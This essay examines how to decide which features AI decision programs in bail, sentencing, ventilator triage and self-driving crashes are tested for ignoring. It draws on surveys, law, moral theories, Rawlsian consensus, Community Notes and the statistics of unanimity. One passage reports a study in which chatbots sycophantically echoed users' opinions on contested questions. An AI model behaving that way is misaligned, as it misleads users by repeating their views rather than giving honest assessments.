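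A tester can recover some features by choosing a narrower task. If the system only has to calculate the guideline range, the law requires neutrality on socioeconomic status and sex, and largely on education, jobs and family. Someone who thinks the law is wrong to ignore a deprived childhood can still agree that such a childhood should not change this calculation. The tests then cover only the first step of sentencing, and even that step has exceptions. For example, a defendant who used special training to commit the crime gets a higher range.

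Evidence about public opinion comes mainly from surveys on bail and on predicting crime, so applying it to prison terms takes a further inference. These surveys also ask whether an input is fair, which is slightly different from asking whether it is relevant. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues could predict with over 85% accuracy whether a person would call an input fair from that person's views on eight of its properties, including its relevance, its reliability, and whether the defendant had any choice about it. A respondent may therefore call an input unfair because the program might have the wrong information. Checking the facts in court would resolve that objection, but not an objection to judging people by things they did not choose.

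*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of this research, reports that people thought race and political affiliation more unfair as inputs than age and health. In one experiment on bail, respondents generally objected to a program that used race or sex, but support rose substantially once they learned that using these traits could lead to better outcomes for minority groups. Many people's objection thus depended on who they thought would suffer. A survey that asks only about the trait does not reveal this, so the crowd's view of race has to be inferred, perhaps unreliably.

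The case for treating sex as irrelevant is weaker than the case for race because, as mentioned earlier, what people say about sex conflicts with how they judge. US law is also divided. The guideline range must be neutral on sex, but in State v. Loomis (2016) Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a judge to consult a COMPAS score that took the defendant's sex into account, because including sex made the score more accurate. A utilitarian might agree with the court, but a retributivist would reply that a woman deserves the same punishment as a man for the same crime.

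| Feature changed | Crowd | Experts | US law | Moral theories | Test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the two sides' arguments | Irrelevant* | Irrelevant* | Irrelevant* | Irrelevant* | Yes |
| Surname, same apparent background | Irrelevant* | Irrelevant* | Irrelevant* | Irrelevant* | Yes |
| Race | Irrelevant* | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant* | Yes |
| Religion | Irrelevant* | Irrelevant | Irrelevant* | Irrelevant* | Yes |
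| Sex | Divided | Irrelevant | Divided | Divided* | No |
| Age | Divided* | Irrelevant | Relevant | Relevant* | No |
| Wealth | Unsettled* | Irrelevant | Unsettled | Divided* | No |
| Education | Divided* | Unsettled* | Relevant | Divided* | No |
| Employment record | Divided* | Unsettled* | Relevant | Divided* | No |
| Family ties | Unsettled* | Unsettled* | Relevant | Relevant* | No |
| Deprived childhood | Unsettled* | Unsettled* | Relevant | Divided* | No |

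The law by itself would exclude all seven of the features that fail, five of them because a judge may consider them. Moral theories would also exclude all seven, though again by inference. The public nearly agrees that education is irrelevant, but the share of online workers who objected to its use in bail decisions is just below a 75% minimum.

Other countries' laws would give a somewhat different table. For instance, Canada's Criminal Code requires judges to pay particular attention to the circumstances of Aboriginal offenders when considering alternatives to prison. If a file mentions only an offender's ancestry, a Canadian judge may have to ask about the circumstances behind it, so two versions of a case that differ only in ancestry are no longer equivalent. This holds even if ancestry is arguably only a sign of what counts, a history of displacement and poverty.

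### Unavoidable car crashes

The widest gap between the public and the experts seems to be over whom a self-driving car should spare. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected nearly 40 million decisions from website visitors in 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw a car that could not stop and chose which of two groups it should kill. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare executives over homeless people, athletic people over overweight ones and, more weakly, women over men.

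A year earlier, a commission on automated driving appointed by Germany's transport ministry had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its ninth rule forbids any distinction by personal features, such as age, sex or physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. Under the same rule, programming a car to reduce the total number of injuries may be acceptable. The rules had no legal force, but in 2021 Germany added a similar ban to its Road Traffic Act. If every option endangers human lives, the car must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. Awad and his co-authors note that the commission's rule conflicts with the preference for the young.

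The website's results may overstate how much the public thinks age, sex, fitness and status should matter, because visitors could not answer that a feature should make no difference. A visitor who considered the pedestrians' sex irrelevant still had to choose one group, and the slightest leaning then decided the answer. Millions of such answers can add up to a clear preference that few of the visitors would defend. Taken at face value, the results would remove all four features from the invariance tests, while German experts and German law would keep them.

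In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) added the missing option of treating human lives equally and found that people generally wanted the car to do so. The Moral Machine's respondents were also volunteers, and disproportionately young men, so they are not a fair sample of the public despite their large number. A tester should therefore not treat the Moral Machine's results as a judgment that sex or status is relevant. They are closer to the revealed preferences in the ventilator experiment, where people who might have rated disability as neutral had to pick a patient.

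If a representative survey with a neutral option confirmed Bigman and Gray's result, moral theories would replace public opinion as the source that excludes the most features. A utilitarian who counts years of life and somebody who believes in fair innings would both spare a child before a pensioner, while a Kantian would refuse to rank the two lives. Because these views disagree about whether age matters, age is excluded whatever the survey shows.

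All four sources might agree that sex and social status are irrelevant. Even a utilitarian, who could in theory prefer to save a surgeon, might accept this, because a car can't tell a surgeon from a tourist, and a rule that let cars guess people's worth from their clothes would do more harm than good. Outside Germany, the tester would still have to establish what the law requires, because few countries have legislated on the question. Until then, only trivial features survive, such as the colour of a pedestrian's coat (provided that it doesn't affect how well the car can see the pedestrian).

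### Presentation, identifiers and personal traits

Presentation and arbitrary identifiers survive in every task, but all their verdicts in both tables are inferences. None of these surveys included a question about whether a defendant should get a longer sentence because the prosecution's argument came second in the file. The strongest reason to label presentation irrelevant, which doesn't depend on surveys, is that a moral theory or a law assigns an answer to the facts of a case. It would contradict itself if it required different answers for two files that state the same facts in a different order or layout.

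The argument works only if the facts are the same, and the order in which patients are listed can carry information. In the ventilator survey, 84% of respondents said a long wait should count in a patient's favour. If a file lists two patients without saying when they arrived, a reader may reasonably assume that the first has waited longer, so swapping them changes who appears to have priority on that basis. The tester has to state the arrival times, or the label is false. Patient numbers cause the same problem if the hospital assigns them on arrival.

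Surnames need similar care. A tester can replace Baker with Turner without changing anything people care about, but a name that suggests a foreign background also changes the defendant's apparent race or nationality. Citizenship divided people much more than race did in the ventilator survey, where 41% would favour a UK citizen and 55% were neutral. A tester who means to vary only race may therefore change the patient's apparent citizenship too, and should state in both versions that the patient is a British citizen.

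Rewording is the least safe of the presentation changes. A tester can usually rephrase a police officer's account of where a car was parked, but tidying up the defendant's own apology may remove signs of remorse that a judge would look for. Bad spelling can also suggest little schooling, whose relevance to sentencing is contested. Rewording only the narration and leaving quoted speech alone is safer.

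Most personal traits drop out because somebody can connect them to need, benefit, danger or blame. Age is connected to all four. An old patient may be frailer and has fewer years to gain, while a young offender may be more impulsive and less to blame. Family ties matter because other people depend on the patient or the prisoner. A social role can matter because others need the person's work, or because the person abused a position of trust. Responsibility for one's condition matters to anyone who thinks people should bear the consequences of their choices, and about 40% of respondents in the ventilator survey would count it against a patient.

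Wealth probably survives in triage, because it has no obvious connection to how much a patient needs a ventilator or would benefit from one. But it is contested in sentencing, where some people see poverty as an excuse and others see a steady income as a sign that the defendant will stay out of trouble.

Race and religion survive even though someone could look for statistical links between them and danger or benefit. They survive because people who accept many other kinds of statistical evidence reject this kind, as have judges and legislators. This agreement is less secure than the agreement about the order of arguments. It took political struggle to reach, and it is firmer against using race to harm a minority than against using it to help one. A tester can partly allow for this by reporting which way a system's answers move, since few people would defend, under any of the four sources,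 a program that gives a Black defendant a longer sentence than a white one.

The unanimity rule gives the most influence to the source that allows the most features to count, and adding another source can remove features from the list but not add any. For example, a tester who consults Canadian law as well as American law has to drop every swap that makes a defendant Aboriginal from the sentencing tests.

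## Does agreement among the sources make a test legitimate?

Suppose a court stops using a bail program because it treated Mr Baker and Mr Turner differently. The developer loses a contract and asks what gave the tester the right to decide that surnames should not count. The tester could answer that surnames are in fact irrelevant, and that agreement among four sources is evidence of this. Or the tester could say that the developer, the court and the defendants each have their own reasons to accept that surnames are irrelevant, so nobody is imposing a disputed moral view on anyone else. The second answer is a claim about legitimacy that comes from political philosophy.

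### Rawls's overlapping consensus

John Rawls developed the idea to explain how people with opposed beliefs could support the same constitution. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, an essay he later reworked for his book *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (1987) assumes that free people will always disagree about religion and what makes life worth living. He thought a state could make everyone share one such outlook only by oppressing people. Yet citizens still need a common standard for judging whether their institutions are just.

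His solution has two stages. Philosophers first work out a conception of justice that covers only the main political, social and economic institutions. They build it from ideas already familiar in a democracy, such as the idea that citizens are free and equal. This conception is free-standing, meaning it doesn't depend on Christianity, utilitarianism or any other general view of morality. Citizens then ask whether they can accept it from within their own outlook. If followers of all the main rival outlooks can accept it, each for their own reasons, there is an overlapping consensus.

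In Rawls's example, three groups support a constitution. Religious believers do so because their faith teaches toleration, and followers of Kant or Mill do so because they value autonomy or individuality. The third group has no wider theory but thinks the constitution's political values normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. All three endorse the same principles on moral grounds.

Rawls contrasts this with a modus vivendi, a bargain that the parties keep only while it suits them. Two hostile states may respect a treaty because breaking it would leave them worse off. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler had a duty to suppress heresy, so any toleration between them would have ended once one side was strong enough. Rawls tells the two kinds of agreement apart by asking whether a group would withdraw its support if it became dominant.

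The same question applies to an irrelevance label. A developer who accepts that race is irrelevant only because they fear lawsuits will abandon the label when the law weakens. A utilitarian who accepts it because judges do more harm than good when they weigh race would keep it even if utilitarians wrote all the laws, provided the facts stayed the same. Rawls was unsure whether utilitarians would support a just constitution, since restricting some people's liberties might sometimes maximise welfare. He hoped they could support it indirectly, as the best means to welfare. The utilitarian who wants judges to ignore surnames supports the label in the same indirect way.

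The law can be a less stable source than a moral theory. When the US Sentencing Commission deleted its statement on socio-economic status, the legal basis for labeling that feature irrelevant weakened, although nobody had given a moral reason for dropping the label.

### Agreement on the verdict alone

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more modest kind of agreement in a 1995 article, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. Judges on the same panel often agree about who should win a case, and perhaps about a narrow rule, while disagreeing about the theory that would justify the result. Sunstein thought they should usually leave the theory alone, because people with different deep convictions can then decide cases together and treat each other with respect. Rawls instead looked for agreement at a more abstract level, in political principles that people could share despite their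 disputes about religion and morality.

The testing strategy looks more like Sunstein's. In the assault case, the retributivist, the utilitarian and the lawyer each had a different reason for calling the change from warehouse worker to delivery driver irrelevant, and most survey respondents choose 0 without giving a reason. These people agree about one swap, but they share no conception of fair sentencing that implies it. Their agreement may still have the stability Rawls wanted if each source would keep its verdict even when the others gained or lost influence, but the unanimity rule does not check for this.

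Even Sunstein's judges hear a case together and know that they agree. The tester's sources may never have heard of one another, and the agreement exists only because the tester compared their verdicts. Can such an agreement justify anything? Philosophers who study public justification, the idea that power over people requires reasons they can accept, are divided on a closely related question. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* states the basic principle as follows:

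A law that coerces people is justified to them exactly when every person i among them has a good enough reason, Rᵢ, to support it.

Consensus theorists require reasons that everybody can share, or at least assess by common standards. Convergence theorists allow people's reasons to differ. If one person has apples and wants bananas, and another has bananas and wants apples, each has a reason to trade, and neither needs to know the other's. On this view, separate verdicts can justify an irrelevance label as long as everyone affected has a sufficient reason to accept them. The consensus view is more common, however, so a tester who appeals to public justification in this way is relying on a minority position.

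Convergence theorists set limits too, commonly requiring that other people can see a person's reason as justified by that person's own standards. Nobody can check this for a respondent who only ticks a box, so a tester who wants to claim this kind of legitimacy should also ask respondents to explain their answers.

### Gabriel's proposal and Mittelstadt's objection

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, brought overlapping consensus into the debate about which values AI systems should follow. He argued against building a single moral theory into machines. No existing theory is likely to contain the whole truth about morality. Even if one did, its supporters couldn't convince everybody else, and a powerful technology that followed it would impose their values on people who reject them. Gabriel therefore considered ways to find principles that people with different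 moral outlooks could endorse.

Human rights were one candidate. People support them for many reasons, some because they think life is sacred and others because rights have proved useful in reducing harm. But Gabriel noticed that rights against being harmed have wide support but give a developer little guidance on what goals to pursue, while rights to goods and services give more guidance and have less support. The unanimity rule involves a similar trade-off, since requiring more agreement leaves fewer features to test.

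Gabriel also considered the codes of AI ethics that companies, governments and other bodies had published. He discusses a 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues of 84 such documents, which found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy, but interpreted these principles in substantially different ways. Companies had written more of the codes than any other group, and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were underrepresented.

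Brent Mittelstadt, whom Gabriel quotes, objected in 2019 that the codes were too vague to guide action and warned against celebrating agreement on "high-level principles that hide deep political and normative disagreement". Two people can both want AI to be fair while one means equal treatment and the other means equal results. Gabriel concluded that it might be premature to speak of an overlapping consensus on AI. Reaching one would take an inclusive process across cultures, principles specific enough to guide decisions, and continued support after people had seen the principles in use.

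Mittelstadt's objection is much weaker against irrelevance labels, at least when they are specific. For example, "This man's sentence should be the same whether he works in a warehouse or drives a delivery van" is hard to interpret in conflicting ways. Sunstein's observation helps explain why, since the sources are agreeing on a case rather than a principle.

However, the disagreement can return when the tester has to decide what counts as a failure. Suppose everyone accepts the label "race is irrelevant to bail", and a program turns out to be slightly more lenient towards Black defendants. Some of them will call this a defect, and others will welcome it as a correction of past bias. They may also disagree about how large a difference counts as a failure. Lukassen and colleagues report a bias only when the excess over the noise floor is clearly above five percentage points. A program with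 an excess of four points would pass, but in a court that handles 10,000 defendants a year it would produce about 400 more changed recommendations than chance alone.

Rawls called agreement on a conception of justice "worthless" unless people also agree on how to assess evidence and apply the conception. Before a test begins, the sources should therefore agree on the margin, how to measure the noise floor, and whether a difference counts in both directions, as well as on which features are irrelevant.

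The agreed features meet Gabriel's condition of specific guidance well but do poorly on inclusiveness, because most of the verdicts in the tables come from Britain, the United States and Germany, or from philosophical theories prominent there. It is unclear whether they meet his third condition, that support would last. A tester could investigate this by showing respondents which programs failed and what happened next, then asking them again whether the feature should make no difference.

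In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) recommend Rawls's approach as a measured response to deep disagreement, and apply it to whether AI systems could ever be persons. They ask whether a system could have the two capacities that Rawls attributes to citizens, a sense of justice and a conception of the good, which lets them avoid the dispute over whether machines can feel. They conclude that in principle it could, even if it felt nothing. Many people will reject this conclusion, although they designed the argument to avoid controversial premises. Similarly, a developer may accept every label beforehand and still dispute the result when its program fails.

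### Whose agreement counts?

Rawls had in mind an agreement among citizens, but expert panels and statutes are not outlooks on life that citizens hold, and the crowd mixes many outlooks. Religious doctrines, which come first in Rawls's example, are not among the four sources, and the moral theories in the triage table are all secular.

The best reply is that the sources stand in for citizens. A survey asks citizens directly, whatever their religion. Moral theories state some of citizens' outlooks more precisely than most respondents could. The law records what citizens' representatives decided through procedures that most people accept. Rawls (2005) argues in *Political Liberalism* that even reasonable citizens rarely agree unanimously on political decisions, so a democratic constitution has to allow voting. Experts have the weakest claim to speak for anyone, and they are mainly useful here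 for getting the facts right, such as which patients are likely to survive.

But a survey's overall result can hide a group that disagrees. Suppose a religious minority makes up 20% of the population. If 95% of the majority say a feature should make no difference and only 20% of the minority do, the total is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%. The feature passes a 75% minimum even though four-fifths of the minority don't consider it irrelevant. A tester who wants to claim an overlapping consensus should therefore apply the minimum within each large religious and political group as well as to the whole sample.

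Somebody also has to decide which sources to consult. Rawls faced a similar choice, because his consensus includes only reasonable doctrines. Reasonable people, in his sense, offer others fair terms of cooperation and accept that honest thinkers will reach different conclusions. He excludes doctrines that cannot support equal basic liberties, and says political liberalism owes them no further answer. Critics reply that the word "reasonable" favours some citizens over others.

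A tester can't avoid excluding some views. If white supremacists had a veto, the tester would have to drop race from every test. Rawls's criterion gives a principled reason to ignore them, since they deny other citizens equal standing. But someone who thinks hospitals should favour minority patients to make up for past injustice may fully accept equal citizenship, so by Rawls's standard this view belongs among the sources. The tester would then have to drop race from the triage tests or narrow the label to forbid only changes that count against the minority patient.

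The tester can at least publish the criterion for including sources before running any tests, and let someone other than the developer apply it. This doesn't make the choice neutral, but others can repeat the exercise with a different list of sources and see which features change.

People also disagree about the unanimity rule itself. A disability campaigner may insist on testing for disability bias whatever a utilitarian thinks. Public justification faces a similar problem, which philosophers call the self-refutation objection. If every exercise of power needs a justification that everyone can accept, then perhaps that requirement needs one too, and many reasonable people reject the requirement. Some defenders argue that the principle can meet its own standard, while others exempt it and argue that the exemption is not arbitrary. A tester has an easier task, because the unanimity rule can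 be one way of choosing tests for one purpose, and campaigners remain free to run other tests.

### The people whom an untested feature leaves exposed

Leaving a feature untested is also a choice, and it can harm people. The triage program described earlier passes the test even though it always ranks disabled people last, and some patients may die if a hospital uses it. The tester did not write the program, but did decide not to check for this fault.

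Many theories of public justification presume in favour of liberty, so they hold that the state should leave people alone if it cannot justify a law to everyone. This default makes sense when people would be free without the law, but without a test, an unchecked program is still used to rank patients and detain defendants.

Detention is also coercion, and it too needs a justification that people can accept. If this requirement applied directly to the bail program, it would reverse the unanimity rule. The program could count unemployment against a defendant only if everyone had sufficient reason to accept that unemployment is relevant. It could not use contested features against anybody, whereas the unanimity rule only stops the tester from checking them.

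This objection is serious because it uses the same principle that was supposed to make the tests legitimate. The best reply is that the two rules answer different questions. The unanimity rule determines when a tester may call a difference a defect, an accusation that can put a developer out of business. Courts and legislatures should decide what information a program may use, by majority vote if necessary. They can forbid a bail program from considering employment even if some experts think it relevant.

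The reply fails if people treat a pass as permission to use the program. A hospital may check a triage program on six agreed features and then advertise it as "tested for fairness". Patients will reasonably assume that it was checked for bias against disabled people, even if disability was not one of the six. The more a court or hospital relies on the result, the weaker the tester's defence that leaving out a feature was just caution.

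Another response comes from the debate about public justification. According to the "empty set" objection, hardly any law survives if every reasonable citizen can veto it. The philosopher Gerald Gaus answered that people usually prefer an imperfect shared rule to no rule. Similarly, somebody who would slightly favour younger patients might still prefer a test that requires neutrality on age to having no check on how a program uses age. But this person would be accepting the test as a compromise, so the tester could no longer claim that everyone considers age irrelevant.

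### Do people trust what opposing camps endorse?

These arguments concern whether a test is justifiable, meaning that people who disagree about morality all have good reason to accept it. Whether they actually trust it is a separate, empirical question. A justifiable test can be unpopular, for instance if a newspaper wrongly reports that the developer paid for it. Many philosophers of public justification ask what people would accept if they were better informed, so they do not treat an opinion poll as decisive. A regulator also has to consider public opinion, because developers can more easily ignore a test that the public distrusts.

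Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, offers some evidence about actual trust. Users write short corrections to misleading posts, and other users rate the corrections as helpful or unhelpful. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

The core of the system is a statistical model that separates agreement across camps from popularity within one camp. In simplified form, it predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

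r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here μ is the average rating and iᵤ is the user's general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The term fᵤfₙ is large when the note suits the user's viewpoint. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint, and X displays the note only if iₙ is high.

Suppose that 90% of left-wing raters and 10% of right-wing raters find note A helpful, while 70% of each side find note B helpful. If 80% of the raters are left-wing, A gets 74% approval and B gets 70%. A would win a simple vote, but the model attributes most of A's support to viewpoint and ranks B higher.

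The evidence on trust is encouraging but indirect. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, concludes that people across the political spectrum appear to trust the notes. Even users whose own posts have received corrections often support the system. The study cites research in which people on both sides found notes significantly more trustworthy than simple labels that flag a post as misinformation.

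However, the difference arose mainly because the notes explained what was wrong with the post. The comparison therefore doesn't show that endorsement by both camps earns trust. To test whether it does, researchers could show everyone the same note and tell only half of them that people from opposing camps had approved it. Until someone tries this with test results, a tester has better evidence for publishing explanations than for advertising agreement. For a failed invariance test, the explanation could be the two files side by side.

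X never displays most of the notes that people write. Fortune (2025) reported an analysis which found that more than 90% of 1.76 million notes from January 2021 to March 2025 remained unpublished. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* counted about 2.18 million proposed notes in June 2026, with 10.9% visible. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that X displayed 8.9% of human-written notes and 18.0% of AI-written notes from September 2025 to March 2026.

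These figures overstate how often the agreement requirement blocks notes, because many notes fail simply because X receives far more than its volunteers can rate. R Street found that 68.5% of human-written notes that reached a final verdict succeeded. That figure understates how often the requirement blocks notes, since it leaves out those that the system blocked because their early support came mostly from one side. The true rate must lie between what the two figures suggest.

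The losses are greater where people are most divided. X displayed only 5.7% of human-written notes on politics. De la Fuente and colleagues examined the 25 proposed notes with the most votes in their data on the 2024 US elections. They judged 11 accurate, necessary and within X's standards, but X had published only two. Posts falsely claiming that the 2020 presidential election had been stolen were among those left without a note. Lack of agreement left some falsehoods uncorrected even though the evidence was clear and plenty of people had voted.

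They also suggest that confidence in the whole system might fall if X displayed more notes on controversial subjects. They have not measured such a decline, but the idea is plausible and directly relevant to invariance tests. A tester who earns public trust by checking surnames and the order of arguments can't assume that the public will still trust them after a first report on disability or age.

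Requiring support from both camps also invites abuse. After a note corrected an influencer's claim that Hurricane Milton was manufactured, the influencer asked more than 100,000 followers to vote against the note. It received many "unhelpful" ratings within an hour, and then it disappeared. A developer could similarly exploit the unanimity rule by commissioning experts to argue that an inconvenient feature is relevant. Because one dissenting source can exclude a feature, the tester should demand as much evidence for a claim of relevance as for a claim of irrelevance.

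The system has also changed since researchers studied trust in it. The publication Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Human volunteers from opposing camps still have to endorse the notes. But if users trusted the notes partly because ordinary people wrote them, the earlier findings may no longer hold.

### Should disagreement stay visible?

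Some recent work on AI holds that hiding disagreement is a fault. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) criticise chatbots that agree with whoever is talking to them. Such a chatbot may express a wide range of opinions across all its conversations, yet each user mainly hears their own opinions repeated. They want chatbots to admit the limits of a view, point out conflicts between values, and change position only for a good reason. In a small trial with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both since superseded, the models tended to follow the user's opinion on contested questions and scored poorly on revising their answers for principled reasons.

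Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, gives a related warning about the moderate, inclusive tone that developers train into language models. A single balanced answer can hide that people fall into several groups with incompatible values, a danger he calls "alignment-induced consensus".

The unanimity rule avoids part of this problem. It requires the tester to look for disputes that an average would hide, such as the one over quality of life in the British ventilator survey, and to keep the disputed features out of the tests.

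If the tester publishes only the results for agreed features, readers see a list of passes and cannot tell that people disagreed about age, disability and past contributions. Vishwarupe and colleagues write about conversations, so their argument doesn't show that a tester must run contested tests. But it does support publishing the complete table of verdicts, which the tester already has, even if the tester doesn't report results on the contested features.

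Justifiability supports the same conclusion. A disabled patient may accept that a tester should not call a program defective on grounds that other reasonable people dispute, but she has much less reason to accept a certificate that does not mention that the tester left disability out of the test.

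## What does requiring unanimity gain in accuracy and lose in coverage?

A developer whose program has failed a surname test may also ask how likely it is that the tester was wrong to treat surnames as irrelevant. How often labels from crowds, experts, laws and moral theories are wrong is hard to measure, because that would require a list of the right answers. But an invented example can show how the error rate depends on the number of sources that must agree.

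### An example with 100 features

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a tester has 100 candidate features, of which 60 are truly irrelevant and 40 are relevant. Each of the four sources passes a feature (labels it irrelevant) with probability 0.85 if it is truly irrelevant and 0.15 if it is relevant. The sources err independently of one another.

A tester who consults one source gets 60 × 0.85 = 51 valid labels and 40 × 0.15 = 6 false ones. Under the unanimity rule, all four sources must pass a feature, which leaves 60 × 0.85⁴ ≈ 31.3 valid labels and 40 × 0.15⁴ ≈ 0.02 false ones. A threshold rule requires only some of the sources to pass it, such as three of four. If each source passes a feature with probability p, at least three of the four pass it with probability 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, which is 0.89 for an irrelevant feature and 0.012 for a relevant one.

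| Rule | Valid labels | False labels | Coverage | Share of labels that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source alone | 51.0 | 6.0 | 85% | 89.5% |
| At least two of four | 59.3 | 4.4 | 99% | 93.1% |
| At least three of four | 53.4 | 0.48 | 89% | 99.1% |
| All four | 31.3 | 0.02 | 52% | 99.9% |

Requiring three of four sources to agree is better in every respect than relying on a single source. Requiring all four loses about 22 more valid labels and avoids less than half a false one. On accuracy alone, unanimity is therefore worthwhile only if one false label does more harm than losing about 48 valid ones.

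The figure of 48 comes from features with exactly one dissenter, which are the ones the two rules treat differently. One vote for "irrelevant" cancels the dissenting vote, which leaves two. Each of these is 0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.7 times as likely if the feature is irrelevant as if it is relevant. The odds were 60 to 40 before anyone voted, so they are now 1.5 × 5.7² ≈ 48 to 1 that the feature is irrelevant and the dissenter is wrong.

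Less reliable sources make the fourth vote more valuable. If the two probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3, the odds would be only about 8 to 1, but unanimity would cover just 24% of the irrelevant features. A single poor source also reduces coverage substantially. If three sources stay at 0.85 and the fourth passes irrelevant features only half the time, coverage drops to 31% under unanimity and 78% under the threshold rule.

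### When all four sources make the same mistake

The sources in the triage and sentencing tables don't look independent. Of the 24 features, ten have four verdicts of "irrelevant", and none of the others has more than one. If real sources behaved like those in the example, about five of the 24 should have had exactly one dissenter. A three-of-four rule would have passed the same ten features, so a tester may gain much less from loosening the rule than the example suggests. This is weak evidence, since many of the verdicts are inferences based on similar reasoning. The sources may also agree because some features are easier for everyone to judge.

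Correlation between the sources matters most when they make the same mistake. Suppose that, for each relevant feature, there is a 5% chance that all four sources share a blind spot and wrongly label it irrelevant. On average, two of the 40 relevant features will then be mislabeled this way under any rule. Unanimity now gives 31.3 valid labels and 2.02 false ones, so about 94% of its labels are valid. The threshold rule gives 53.4 valid labels and 2.46 false ones, so about 96% are valid.

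Unanimity still produces slightly fewer false labels, but they make up a larger share of a shorter list. A developer who has failed one test cares about the share, because it is the chance that the label behind that test is wrong. If the tester applies the whole list, the total number of false labels matters too.

In this version of the example, about 98% of the features with exactly one dissenter are truly irrelevant, compared with 94% of the features that all sources agree are irrelevant. This is because a dissent proves that the sources did not share a blind spot.

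Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in a model of police line-ups. Half of the suspects are guilty, and a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But in 1% of line-ups the procedure is faulty (perhaps nobody else fits the description), and each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Guilt becomes more likely as the first three witnesses agree, then less likely as more do, and its probability never reaches 95%. Witnesses make so many honest mistakes that a faulty line-up better explains a long run of identical answers.

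Gunn and colleagues also cite a rule of ancient Jewish law. In most capital cases, 23 judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court, heard the evidence, and if all of them voted to convict, the defendant went free. The researchers argue that the rule makes statistical sense, though they admit that their calculation is rough, partly because judges talk to one another.

Most of the unanimous features are still irrelevant, so a tester should not copy the Sanhedrin and throw them out. The result also assumes that a blind spot always affects all four sources. If it affected only three, and the fourth judged as well as before, about 99% of the unanimous labels would be valid, against 96% under the threshold rule. Unanimity is therefore valuable when at least one source is likely to avoid the others' mistakes. Adding a fifth source with the same blind spot as the other four would lower the share of unanimous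 labels that are valid from 94% to 93%.

### Have whole societies agreed on a false label?

For centuries, English law treated a wife's refusal as irrelevant to whether her husband had raped her. The House of Lords abandoned the rule only in 1991. A tester in 1800 might have found that the public, lawyers and most moral writers all accepted it. By 1869, the utilitarian John Stuart Mill had attacked a husband's power to force himself on his wife. If a tester had counted Mill's view among the moral theories, a unanimity rule would have prevented a wife's refusal from being labelled irrelevant. A rule requiring only three of four sources to agree could still have allowed that label.

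In other cases one source misled the rest. As late as the 1980s, surgeons operated on some newborns with little or no pain relief, partly because many doctors believed that newborns could not feel pain. A utilitarian who trusted the doctors would have seen no reason to count the babies' pain. Parents and courts relied on medical opinion too, so all four verdicts would have rested on the same factual error.

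Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our own society is probably guilty of serious wrongdoing without knowing it, because most other societies have been, including many that were proud of their morals. Williams mentions the Romans, who owned slaves and crucified people but thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice.

His other argument is that there are many different ways to be badly wrong, so at least one mistake is fairly likely even if each is improbable. The same reasoning applies to a list of labels. With 40 relevant features and an independent 5% chance of a shared blind spot about each, the chance of at least one blind spot is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. A tester can't learn from history whether 5% is the right figure, but history does make zero hard to believe.

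### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 Condorcet proved that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. This gives a mathematical basis for treating agreement as evidence of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his two conditions. Each voter must be right with the same probability, above one half, and whether one voter is right must be independent of whether the others are. Under these conditions, if each source is right 85% of the time, a majority vote is right 94% of the time with three sources and 97% with five.

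Condorcet's jury theorem supports majority voting, not unanimity. Requiring every source to agree rejects more valid labels as the number of sources grows. If each source independently recognizes a truly irrelevant feature 85% of the time, ten sources will all recognize it only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). Requiring unanimity can be sensible if accepting a false label is much worse than rejecting a valid one, but the theorem does not show that it is.

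The independence condition is harder to satisfy. Votes can be correlated even if the voters vote in secret and never meet, because they have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or used the same methods. The four sources share many such influences. Legislators read opinion polls and take advice from experts. Philosophers often test their theories against moral intuitions they share with the public, and the people who answer surveys have grown up under the law.

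Later versions of the theorem allow for common causes and have less optimistic conclusions. In one of them, as the number of sources grows, the majority's reliability approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. In the example with blind spots, the circumstances are misleading for 5% of the relevant features, so even a majority of a thousand such sources would get those features wrong.

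A tester can reduce this problem by choosing sources that learn about the world in different ways and asking them separately before they confer. Discussion is still useful afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it usually improves individual judgments because people share what they know, although it can also spread misleading evidence. A tester who records the verdicts before and after discussion can see whether somebody changed their mind because of a new fact or just followed the others.

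Condorcet's theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, and some philosophers doubt that moral questions do. If a tester takes "irrelevant" to mean only "what these four sources agree to ignore", the sources' agreement isn't evidence of anything further. The tester can then defend the test as legitimate, but not as accurate.

### What does a false label cost?

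In the original example without blind spots, the best rule depends on how many valid labels the tester would give up to avoid one false label. If that number is below 0.05, one vote out of four is enough. Requiring two votes is best between 0.05 and about 1.5, three between 1.5 and 48, and all four above 48. Where a particular use falls on this scale is a matter of judgment.

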